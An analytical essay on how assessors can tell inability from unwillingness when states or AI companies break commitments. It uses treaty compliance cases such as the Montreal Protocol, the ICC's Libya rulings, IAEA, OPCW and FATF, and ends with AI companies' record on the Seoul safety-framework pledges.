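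Concealment is usually evidence of unwillingness, since a party that lacks engineers can get help by showing that it lacks them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that other parties could treat a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or make it a violation in itself. But parties also hide things to protect security or trade secrets, or to avoid embarrassment. If an agreement punishes every failure, even a party that cannot comply has a reason to hide. Chayes and Chayes recount that during the SALT I arms agreement, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it modified them, despite having promised not to obstruct Soviet monitoring by deliberate concealment. The shelters looked suspicious, but they didn't establish that the United States had exceeded its missile limits.

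The Seoul commitments exempt some sensitive information from publication, so a company that doesn't publish its test results may be within its rights. A refusal to show them to its own government in confidence is harder to explain. A false statement is stronger evidence of unwillingness than either, because a shortage of staff would rarely explain it.

### What the party does with its means

A party that cannot comply because it lacks engineers should welcome an offer of engineers. The United Nations committee that monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a binding treaty, often hears from governments that say they cannot afford to comply. Among other things, it considers whether the state asked for international help or rejected offers without sufficient reason, according to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' *Economic, social and cultural rights*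 (2017).

Refusing help can still be reasonable. A government may fear that foreign testers will spy, and a company may not want a competitor's evaluators near its model weights. The assessor can then ask whether the party proposed another form of help. Using help is better evidence of willingness than accepting it, since nearly any party would accept free money. The UN committee has found states in breach for leaving part of their social budgets unspent, and an AI institute that accepts a grant for ten engineers but hires none in two years would deserve similar suspicion.

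An outsider can also compare a party with its peers. If others with similar means kept the promise, lack of means is a poor explanation for breaking it. The Social and Economic Rights Fulfillment (SERF) Index applies this idea to human rights. It estimates what a country could achieve at its level of income per person and judges the country against that level (*Overview 2025*, 2025). A poor country with modest school enrolment can therefore score better than a rich one with higher enrolment. Because income is only one of the things a government needs, *Measuring Compliance* (2017) builds on the index with a method that includes several explanatory factors. The method also allows for some statistical noise.

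The method works less well for frontier AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they differ in money, computing power and corporate structure. An unexplained gap might come from bad management or bad luck as easily as from lack of will. Comparing companies with their peers also fails to reveal neglect that they all share, such as when every company skips a test because its rivals do.

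An assessor can also compare a party's record across its different duties. A party that meets expensive duties but misses cheap ones can't easily blame a general lack of resources. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (2007) stated that some duties need no significant spending, and that low-cost programmes are possible even during severe shortages. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on testing its AI models but never publishes the short explanation it promised would find it hard to blame a lack of resources.

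But a duty that takes little money to meet can still carry other risks, for instance if publication invites lawsuits. Outsiders also misjudge which duties are easy to meet. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, members had to report their consumption each year, which sounds easy. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported fully, and Chayes and Chayes report that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't comply without technical help.

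Budgets and staffing show what a party put first. The UN committee sees it as an indicator of non-compliance when a state spends significantly more on unrelated areas than on health, education and similar needs, and it has criticised states whose military spending far exceeded their social spending. For an AI company, an outsider would compare the people and computing power it gives to risk assessment with what it gives to building and selling the next model.

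That ratio can mislead because a thorough evaluation may need thirty people whether the company employs three hundred or thirty thousand, so a small share may be enough at a large company. Companies can also inflate the ratio by relabeling ordinary product work as safety. A change over time is usually more informative than a single figure. If a company halves its evaluation team in a year when its total staff doubles, a general shortage of money or people is unlikely to be the reason.

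### What changes over time

A party that starts complying as soon as a breach brings serious consequences could probably have complied earlier. The European Union's proceedings against its member states raise the pressure in steps, so they give some idea of how often this happens. *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke, 2009) counts 5,285 formal opinions that the European Commission issued against twelve states between 1978 and 1999. Only 1,646 of these cases went to court, 808 reached a ruling, and the Commission took 115 back to court because the state had ignored the first judgment.

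Some of the states had surely been able to comply all along, but others may have already been drafting the missing law and finished it while the case was under way. Pressure can also make a state able to comply, for example by leading a finance ministry to pay for inspectors. The outcome therefore doesn't show that most of the states could have complied from the start.

Failure to respond is just as hard to interpret. Börzel and colleagues expected states with weak administrations to take longer to settle cases. They concluded that administrative capacity helps states overcome involuntary failures, while power lets them endure long proceedings. Once the European Commission had opened proceedings, cases lasted an average of 2.1 years for Italy and 2.0 for Germany, even though Germany's administration was far more efficient. A slow response alone therefore doesn't show that a state's administration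 is weak.

An agreed plan gives the assessor more evidence. Under the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 12* (1999), on the right to food, states should set verifiable benchmarks and a timetable for reaching their goals. A party that is unable to comply should gradually make progress against such a plan if it receives help, while an unwilling party will tend to fall behind without a good reason.

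An unwilling party may negotiate milestones that it can meet without changing much, such as appointing a director and publishing a strategy. An honest party may also miss a milestone because the science is slower than anyone hoped. Repeated failure to take steps the party controls, like advertising jobs or introducing a bill, is therefore much better evidence of unwillingness than repeated failure on steps that depend on a technical advance.

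### How imitation weakens a sign

Some invented numbers illustrate how far a sign should move an assessor. Imagine 200 parties that have missed the same duty, of which 100 are unable and 100 unwilling. A donor offers all of them technical help. Suppose that 80 of the unable parties accept, and 30 of the unwilling ones. Before the offer, the chance that any given party was unable was 50 percent. Among the 110 that accepted, it is

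80 / (80 + 30) ≈ 73 percent.

Of the 90 parties that refused the offer, 20 (about 22 percent) are unable to comply. The offer helps the assessor somewhat in telling inability from unwillingness, but more than a quarter of the parties that accepted it are unwilling.

Suppose the unwilling parties learn that the donor treats acceptance as evidence of good faith. They lose nothing by accepting, so 70 of them do, while the unable parties behave as before. The chance that a party which accepts is unable falls to 80 / (80 + 70), or only about 53 percent.

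These results also depend on the share of parties that are unable to comply. If only 40 of the 200 were unable, the original acceptance rates would give 32 unable and 48 unwilling parties among those accepting, so a party that accepted would have a 40 percent chance of being unable. An assessor who thinks most failures are deliberate may reasonably still think so after one favourable sign.

A second sign, such as a party reporting its own failure, can help. If this were as strong a sign of inability as accepting help was at first, and the two were independent, a party that did both would have about an 88 percent probability of being unable to comply. But a party imitating inability will probably do both, so the second sign adds much less, and even eight friendly gestures may amount to only one piece of evidence.

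A sign is informative only if an unwilling party has more to lose by giving it than an unable one does. The donor could require recipients to open their hiring records and admit its staff. An honest party would lose some time and privacy, while a dishonest one would risk exposure. If these terms cut acceptance to 60 unable and 10 unwilling parties, the chance that an accepting party is unable would rise to 86 percent. But 40 unable parties would now go without help.

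*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. A government or company can stake its reputation on a public promise, take on a cost upfront, accept continuing costs such as regular verification, or invest in something that repays the cost only if the government or company later behaves in a certain way. Computing power bought for a testing institute could be the last kind of signal, because a government that never meant to run tests would waste most of the money, unless it could use the machines for something else.

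*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) found in experiments that all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only the last did so when they were low. A credible signal can still be false, however, because credibility means only that observers believe it.

When the stakes are large enough, even expensive gestures may not be reliable evidence that a party intends to comply. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that an aggressive state might feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word, because the prize would far exceed the usual penalty for breaking a promise. A company racing for a decisive lead might likewise make expensive gestures without intending to comply.

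### Cases that don't sort neatly

A party may be unable to comply because it earlier chose not to acquire the means. Suppose a company accepts the Seoul commitments, hires no evaluators for two years, and then reports at launch that it has nobody who can assess its new model. The report is true, but the company could have avoided the shortage. The assessor should ask whether the party had the means on the due date and whether it could have acquired them at reasonable cost after making the promise. If it lacked them but could have acquired them, it was unwilling, even though it now needs help before it can comply. This company would also have broken its public but not legally binding promises to invest in its evaluation methods and provide sufficient resources.

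*The Maastricht Guidelines on Violations of Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1997), written by a group of more than thirty experts, make a similar distinction. If an earthquake temporarily closes a school, the closure is beyond the state's control, whereas abolishing a social security scheme without an adequate replacement could indicate unwillingness. Most AI cases will fall between these examples. A small state might have foreseen that it would need engineers but been unable to match what AI companies pay.

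People within a government or company may also disagree about a commitment. A minister may sincerely want models tested while officials delay the work. Officials who dislike a commitment tend to dispute its wording, so obstruction can look like honest confusion about what it requires. An outsider can learn more from how the leaders used their powers. A minister who could have overruled the officials but didn't want the argument chose to let the delay continue. If compliance needed money or a law that only a hostile parliament could provide, the government was unable to comply, although the state as a whole was unwilling. Sending engineers would then help little, and outside pressure would work only if it reached parliament. Leaders can also use obstruction that suits them as an excuse, so any attempt to overcome it is better evidence of willingness than their speeches.

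A similar question arises when a state fails to control a company. The Maastricht Guidelines hold states responsible when private companies within their jurisdiction harm economic, social and cultural rights and the state did not exercise due diligence, or reasonable care, to prevent it. If states one day make binding promises about frontier AI, an assessor could apply the same standard by checking whether the government proposed the laws it needed, used the ones it had, and asked for cooperation if the computers were abroad. A government that did all this and still failed was probably unable to comply. If it never asked the company for anything, it can't know that the company would have refused.

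A party can be both unable and unwilling to comply. A government might lack engineers and also welcome the shortage as an excuse. Training alone would then produce engineers the government didn't use, and penalties alone would punish an institute that couldn't do the work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises another possibility, that well-intentioned companies can't afford better practices while their competitors avoid the expense. Such companies are willing to act only if the others do too. It helps to judge each duty separately, because a party may be unable to test for one risk and unwilling to publish what it knows about another.

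The reason a party fails to comply can also change over time. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which a signal that was truthful when a state sent it becomes unreliable because new people take office or the same people change their aims. A diagnosis of inability can go out of date in the same way. If an institute had no engineers in its first year and has twenty in its third, a lack of engineers no longer explains a missed test. A party can also go from unwilling to unable, as when a new government wants to comply but inherits an institute that its predecessor ran down.

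### Whether the motive matters at all

Some would object that outsiders should record whether a party did what it promised and ignore the reasons. Nobody can observe a government's motives, and a government or company may not have a single motive. An untested model is equally dangerous whether its developer was unable to test it or careless. A party that expects leniency for lacking evaluators also has less reason to hire them.

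Whether a party has breached a commitment should depend largely on what it did rather than why. A missed deadline should be recorded even when the explanation is sympathetic, because a record that left out all such failures would soon be useless. Performance should also decide the first response when the danger is immediate. If a company is about to release a model that it hasn't assessed, the case for delay is the same whatever the reason for the omission.

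The cause of non-compliance matters when someone has to choose a lasting remedy, because help and penalties suit different causes. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025) likewise treats intent and good faith as important for understanding non-compliance. Anyone who chooses a remedy without considering the cause is relying on an unstated guess about it.

An assessor only needs to predict what the party would do if it received help or if breach had worse consequences, and the party's past conduct is evidence about both. Excusing inability could reward weakness, but the test for chosen incapacity removes much of that risk because a party that neglected to build capacity isn't excused. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, so an assessor should state how confident it is and revise the diagnosis as the party responds.

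### Questions for an assessor

The order matters, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. What exactly did the party promise, by when, and would failure break a law, a treaty or only a public promise?
2. Could a reasonable reader think that the party had complied? If so, settle the meaning before looking for a motive, unless the party adopted its reading only after it had failed.
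3. What money, staff, technology and legal power did the duty require, and did the party have them on the due date? If it had them all, and had enough time to use them, inability is very unlikely.
4. If something was missing, could the party have obtained it after making the promise? Look for job advertisements, budget requests, draft laws and requests for help.
5. What did comparable parties manage, and what did this party spend on other aims in the same period?
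6. What did the party disclose, to whom, and how likely was discovery at the time?
7. What did it do when someone offered suitable help, or when breach became more expensive?
8. Which of the favourable signs could an unwilling party have produced cheaply? Give those little weight, and don't count several gestures as independent if one decision could explain them all.
9. What should the party be able to do by a given date if the diagnosis is right? Agree on that date with the party, and repeat the assessment when it arrives.

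## How have other treaties told the two apart?

Several international bodies have had to decide whether a state was unable or unwilling to keep a promise. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a separate legal definition to each. Most other bodies have no such definitions and have relied on what the state disclosed, how it behaved once others knew of the failure, and whether it kept to a plan. All of these cases concern binding law except those from the Financial Action Task Force, whose standards against money laundering are not treaty obligations.

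### Two legal definitions and one excuse

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the court must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can take a case if its judges find that a state is either unwilling or unable to carry out the proceedings itself. A state is unwilling if its proceedings serve to shield the suspect, or if it delays them without justification or conducts them with bias, in a way inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that it can't obtain the accused or the evidence or otherwise carry out the proceedings. If a state does nothing at all,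 the court can act without determining why.

Twelve experts advised the ICC's prosecutor on these tests in an informal paper, *The principle of complementarity in practice* (2003). They expected unwillingness to be harder to prove than inability, because a prosecutor must usually infer it from circumstantial evidence and is in effect accusing the authorities of deception. They suggested comparing a delay with the usual delay for similar cases in the same country. Unusual haste can be suspicious too, since a government may want to whitewash a crime quickly. But they advised against inferring unwillingness from a trial's outcome, even the acquittal of someone who seems obviously guilty, partly because the ICC would then have judged the suspect guilty before its own trial.

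The experts would give a cooperative state the benefit of the doubt and require anyone alleging bad faith to prove it on the balance of probabilities. A state that turned away observers or withheld information would lose some of that protection, because the judges could draw adverse inferences. If only the state had the relevant facts, they might also require it to show that its proceedings were genuine. A state would not count as unable merely because it was poorer than others.

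Two Libyan cases show how much a finding of inability or unwillingness can depend on the particular duty. After the 2011 uprising, both the ICC and the new Libyan government wanted to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the fallen ruler, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the ruler's intelligence chief. In May 2013, the ICC found Libya unable to try Gaddafi (ICC, 2013). A militia in the town of Zintan had held him since November 2011, and Libyan law did not allow the government to try him in his absence. Officials could not interview two witnesses held in detention centres outside the government's control, and attempts to find Gaddafi a lawyer had failed. The judges had "no doubt" that the central government was making every effort to obtain his transfer. Having found Libya unable, they did not examine whether it was willing. Libya had also failed to show that its investigation covered the same conduct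 as the ICC's.

Five months later, the ICC (2013) reached the opposite result for al-Senussi. Libya was still dangerous, it had not shown that it could protect witnesses, and al-Senussi had no lawyer either. But the government had him in custody. Its investigators had collected witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents, and the case had moved to the next stage. The judges found no sign that Libya was shielding him, and thought the security situation was the main reason he had no lawyer. The appeals judges upheld both rulings in 2014, according to the ICC's *Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi case*.

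Libya was therefore able to try one man but not the other in the same year, so a single finding about its courts would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

In al-Senussi's appeal, the ICC's judges also gave "unwilling" a narrow meaning. It mainly covers proceedings that would let a suspect evade justice, so a state eager to convict someone in an unfair trial does not usually count as unwilling. The judges said it could in extreme cases, such as a trial that is little more than a prelude to an execution.

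General international law also accepts inability as an excuse, but the test is stricter. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it "materially impossible" to meet an obligation. It can't do so if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had accepted the risk. No standing body applies the rule, so it matters mainly when a dispute reaches a court or arbitrators.

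The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 shows how little force majeure excuses. Two French agents had taken part in sinking a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, and France had agreed to keep them on a Pacific island for three years. It took both home early, citing one agent's health and the other's pregnancy. The arbitrators accepted that a medical emergency could justify the first departure on other grounds, but they rejected force majeure because a duty that has become difficult or burdensome is not impossible to perform.

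Suppose a treaty required governments to test AI models, and one government could not match the salaries that companies pay engineers. Force majeure would probably not excuse it, because hiring would be difficult but not impossible. If the government had also cut its institute's budget, that would count against it. Yet it might still be unable to run the tests this year, and money might solve the problem. The doctrine determines legal responsibility, not whether help or pressure would work. The existing AI declarations create no legal obligation for force majeure to excuse.

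### Russia and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the binding treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, has its own procedure for examining non-compliance outside a court. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), other parties or the treaty's secretariat can raise a suspected failure. A party can also report itself if it concludes it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts", and it must explain what it thinks is the cause. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then identifies the facts and possible causes "as best it can", and the Meeting of the Parties, to which all members belong, makes the decision. The committee can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation.

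At first the committee dealt mostly with missing data. In *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, Victor (1996) counted sixteen cases in which the committee invited parties to explain why they had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate. Half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or submitted data shortly before it. Mauritania responded almost immediately when the treaty's aid fund threatened to cut it off. These countries probably already had some means of reporting. But Victor thought that funding for data collection had done even more than questioning to improve reporting by developing countries.

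Russia was a much harder case. The Soviet Union had joined the protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, with no right to the aid developing countries received. Russia accepted stricter limits in January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet collapse. In May 1995, it announced that it could not meet the 1 January 1996 deadline for phasing out the main chemicals. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, emphasises that Russia never renounced the treaty's aims. Russia was also more than $54 million behind on its payments to the aid fund, and complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help.

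Russia's admission was not entirely voluntary. Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine had planned to ask the Meeting of the Parties for five extra years, but the committee treated the request as a self-report and examined each country separately. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, had money for Russian projects but wanted the committee to approve Russia's plan first. Victor notes that Russia provided its full baseline data only when it needed them for that approval. Many observers privately doubted the data, and nobody could verify them independently.

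In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, from December 1995, the parties recommended international aid for Russia but did not simply accept its explanation. They asked for more evidence of its political commitment and its plans to enforce trade rules. Payment would depend on settling any questions about its reports or actions with the committee. The parties also restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia objected strongly, because it had hoped to earn foreign currency by recycling and selling them. Russia seems to have been unable to afford a quick phase-out, but its resistance on exports looks more like unwillingness.

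By 1998, Russia had made some progress. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* reports that Russia's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. In 1996, Russia produced 16,770 tonnes of the main group of chemicals, well below the 28,000 its plan allowed. These results may be due as much to the decline of Russian industry as to the government's efforts. The parties agreed to treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it met its yearly targets, and warned that they would consider trade measures if it did not.

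The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* records that Russia then missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. Russia told the committee that it had closed production on 20 December 2000, about six months after the date in its plan and almost five years after the treaty's deadline. Its data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out, and the parties commended its efforts. Foreign donors had helped by paying the Russian producers, but only after confirming that the plants had closed, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The outcome suggests that Russia was willing to comply once someone else paid much of the cost, though it doesn't show that Russia couldn't have paid more itself.

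North Korea exceeded its limit by far less than Russia, which in 1996 consumed 13,955 weighted tonnes of chemicals that it should have phased out. The Ozone Secretariat's *ImpCom75 recommendations* note that North Korea reported consuming 51.43 weighted tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a later group of ozone-destroying chemicals, after promising to stay below 50.7. But it gave no explanation or revised plan despite repeated requests, and the committee expressed "serious concern". North Korea's silence suggests unwillingness, although UN sanctions have also held up equipment that would have helped it comply.

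All of this depended on what governments reported, and a much larger violation went unreported for years. By 2010, the treaty had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that global emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted they used the chemical, partly because it was cheap.

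China had banned production, and its government responded to the findings with inspections and closures. Global emissions fell sharply in 2019. The speed of the fall suggests that officials could have stopped much of the production earlier, but it doesn't show whether they had known about it. Air measurements can locate a violation, but they would be the same whether a government never looked for illegal factories or looked and missed them. The parties discussed the emissions and asked for information, but never formally found China in non-compliance.

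### Hidden experiments in South Korea and Iran

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. The agency's board of 35 governments decides whether a state is in non-compliance. If the board finds that it is, the agency's statute requires the board to inform the UN Security Council. The statute does not define non-compliance or require the board to consider its cause, so the board has considerable discretion.

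In August 2004, South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Enrichment increases the share of the isotope that can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and a little of the material had come close to weapons grade. South Korea also acknowledged that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about the laser experiments. But it disclosed them only after a new agreement had widened its reporting duties, and it had previously refused to let inspectors visit laser laboratories.

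In November 2004, the board expressed serious concern. It also noted that the quantities were small, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council.

Iran's undeclared work was much larger, and Iran did more to hide it. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors later established that Iran had imported, processed and enriched uranium without reporting it. Iran had renovated a workshop in Tehran before inspectors could take samples there, and it changed its account when the evidence contradicted what it had said. In September 2005, the board found Iran in non-compliance and cited its history of concealment. Twenty-two governments voted for the resolution, Venezuela voted against it, and twelve abstained. The board reported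 Iran to the Security Council the following February.

Both states had the means to fill in a declaration. South Korea argued that its government had not controlled its own scientists, which would be a kind of inability. The board in effect accepted that South Korea's experiments were isolated lapses, but it saw a policy of concealment in Iran.

Politics also affected both decisions. The board had known most of the relevant facts about Iran since November 2003, but it delayed a finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated. It found Iran in non-compliance only after Iran resumed processing uranium in August 2005. South Korea was an American ally and a respected member of the agency. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's inspections department, later criticised the board for not finding South Korea in non-compliance as well. His criticism seems right as a matter of consistency,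 because failing to declare enrichment is a breach even if the amount is small. The board could have recorded the breach and still responded mildly.

The board had done nearly the same thing with Libya a few months earlier. Libya had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and agreed to dismantle it. The board found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only.

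### Late destruction and incomplete declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention required its original members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them by April 2007, with a possible extension to April 2012. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections, and its member governments decide what to do when a member fails to comply.

The United States and Russia had declared by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, and both missed the final deadline for destroying them. By then, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its stock and Russia about 60 percent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Russia's main explanation was cost, and other countries helped pay for its destruction plants.

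The United States had the money, but people living near several storage sites opposed incineration, and Congress required the army to look for other methods, which took years to develop and build. By the test Tallberg applies to European governments, much of this delay reflected a preference, because American lawmakers could have chosen a faster method. Their reasons for not doing so were defensible, but the United States still broke a binding deadline.

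In December 2011, the OPCW's members voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to let states continue destroying their chemical weapons after the deadline, with closer reporting and new completion dates. The members did not declare the late states in violation. Inspectors were monitoring the destruction and could compare what remained with what each state had declared, so other governments had good evidence that the work was continuing.

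Syria got rid of its declared chemicals faster. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them by mid-2014, despite the civil war.

But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces of chemicals that it did not account for, and Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times without resolving their questions. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in March 2017. The organisation's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. It did not, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. War might explain lost records or sites that officials couldn't reach, but not attacks by the state's own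 air force. When the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised cooperation and gave inspectors access, which suggests that the old government's unwillingness had been a large part of the problem.

Verifying destruction provides assurance only about the weapons a state has declared. About six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent of a type the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. If Britain was right, Russia had kept or made an undeclared weapon while inspectors were confirming the destruction of its declared stock.

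### Commitments and action plans against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards are voluntary in that no treaty imposes them, which makes them the closest of these examples to the current AI commitments. But banks and governments act on FATF's findings, so ignoring the standards can be expensive.

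Experts from other countries evaluate a country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results usually gets a year to improve. If serious weaknesses remain, FATF asks for a high-level political commitment, typically from a minister, and agrees on an action plan with deadlines. Its member governments decide by consensus which countries to list.

Countries that make the commitment and work on the plan go on the grey list, for increased monitoring. The black list is for countries with the most serious weaknesses that have not made enough progress or have refused to engage. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to dealings with countries on the black list or, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

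Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. It missed several deadlines but kept completing parts of its plans, and FATF removed it after it finished all 34 items and assessors visited. Myanmar agreed to a plan in February 2020 but had not done most of it by the last deadline in September 2021. FATF moved it to the black list in October 2022.

Myanmar's case shows a weakness in the method. The army had seized power in February 2021, and a government in the middle of a civil conflict may have lost the ability to carry out the plan as well as the will. FATF observed only that the work had stopped. Iran's case is ambiguous in another way. Its government made a political commitment in 2016, but other state bodies held up the ratification of two international conventions that the plan required. When FATF called for full countermeasures in February 2020, it judged Iran as a whole, although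 some of the country's leaders had apparently wanted to comply.

A minister can easily sign a letter, so progress on the plan is more informative than the political commitment. FATF also makes some allowance for weak capacity before it lists a country. Since 2024, it has given the least developed countries lower priority for review unless they pose a significant risk, and it can allow them more time to prepare.

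FATF decides by consensus, which gives some protection to countries with influential friends. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, but it did not put Russia on its black list or its grey list, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to.

### Evidence or politics?

The ICC had the most direct evidence of ability, because it could see whether Libya held the suspect and had built a case. The other bodies gave more weight to openness and steady progress. They were more patient with a large failure that inspectors or other governments could follow than with a smaller one that a party would not explain. For example, Russia had far more CFCs at issue than North Korea, and the United States had far more chemical weapons than Syria.

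Power could explain much of the same pattern. The United States and Russia were too important to expel from the chemical weapons treaty, and South Korea had allies on the IAEA's board that Iran lacked. Werksman describes Russia as a linchpin of the ozone treaty because Russia was the only producer of ozone-depleting substances in its region and supplied at least 20 other countries. Parties that want to keep such a country in a treaty have a reason to believe its excuses.

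Cases where openness and power would predict different treatment are more useful. Libya had few friends in 2003, but it received mild treatment after it disclosed its nuclear programme. Russia was powerful in 1995, but the other parties restricted its exports over its objection. These cases suggest that disclosure and conduct had some effect independent of power. China's treatment over CFC-11 suggests that power also mattered, since no formal finding followed strong evidence of illegal production. There are too few cases to say how much each factor contributed. States that expect a sympathetic hearing may also be more willing to confess, so their openness may partly result from their influence.

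### What does not carry over to AI

These bodies dealt with governments, even where the people responsible were scientists or factory owners. Companies made the Seoul commitments, and there is no body like the ozone committee to ask a company why it missed one. A government could ask, but it may be protecting the company.

The procedures are also slow. Under the ozone treaty, a party has three months or longer to answer a complaint, the secretariat can take up to six months to pass the matter on, and the committee normally meets twice a year. The delay was tolerable in Russia's case because the chemicals were still doing the same kind of damage when the case ended. An AI company could release and replace a model before such a committee first discussed it. A two-year action plan might also require tests that no longer measure the most serious risks.

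Patience also carries different risks for AI than for chemical weapons. Stored chemical weapons awaiting destruction under inspection are dangerous, but the danger is fairly well understood and falls as they are destroyed. If a company releases the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can reliably recall the copies.

Finally, the older bodies could usually judge a party against a standard it had not written itself. The ozone committee could compare Russia's consumption with a limit in tonnes, and inspectors could count the shells left in a depot. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chooses its own risk thresholds, and researchers still disagree about which tests show that a model has reached one. Progress against a company's plan is therefore weaker evidence of willingness, unless someone outside the company has judged whether the plan is demanding enough.

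## Which AI companies have failed to do what they promised, and why?

Eight of the twenty companies that accepted the Seoul commitments had still not published a safety framework for severe risks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The commitments are voluntary, so these companies broke a public promise but no law or treaty. No official body records failures, so the evidence comes from nonprofits, academics and journalists, many of whom want companies to adopt stricter safety practices.

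### Who has published a safety framework

Four of the twenty companies joined days before the deadline, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Soon after the summit, METR listed eleven published frameworks, one of them a draft from xAI. If that draft counts, ten of the original sixteen companies had a framework, as did Magic, one of the late joiners. IBM and Samsung had published only narrower documents. Seven companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

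Nvidia's framework brought the number of published frameworks to twelve by March 2025, according to METR (2025), which still listed twelve in December. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Lack of time was a plausible excuse in February 2025, especially for companies that had joined that week, but a poor one by the end of the year, since Nvidia had needed only a few weeks.

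The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, used a stricter count and found that ten of the original sixteen had missed some part of the pledge, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports from the same tracker that six companies met the commitments, four met them partly and six fell short. Six original signatories had published no framework for severe risks, the same number that fell short, so the four partial cases were probably companies whose frameworks the Midas Project considered incomplete.

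A published framework fulfils the promise only if it covers what the companies agreed at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and rules on when to test. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul commitments call for a halt in the extreme case. METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence can count as much as a detailed procedure.

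Some of the wording is very loose. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, and Meta limited some security measures in its framework to what was "commercially practicable". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks and concluded that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept vague commitments. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of those practices was already in at least one company's framework, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of the gap. A small company may still lack the resources to carry them out.

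Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required the largest American developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Failing to keep some previously voluntary commitments could therefore now violate state law.

### Google and the missing Gemini report

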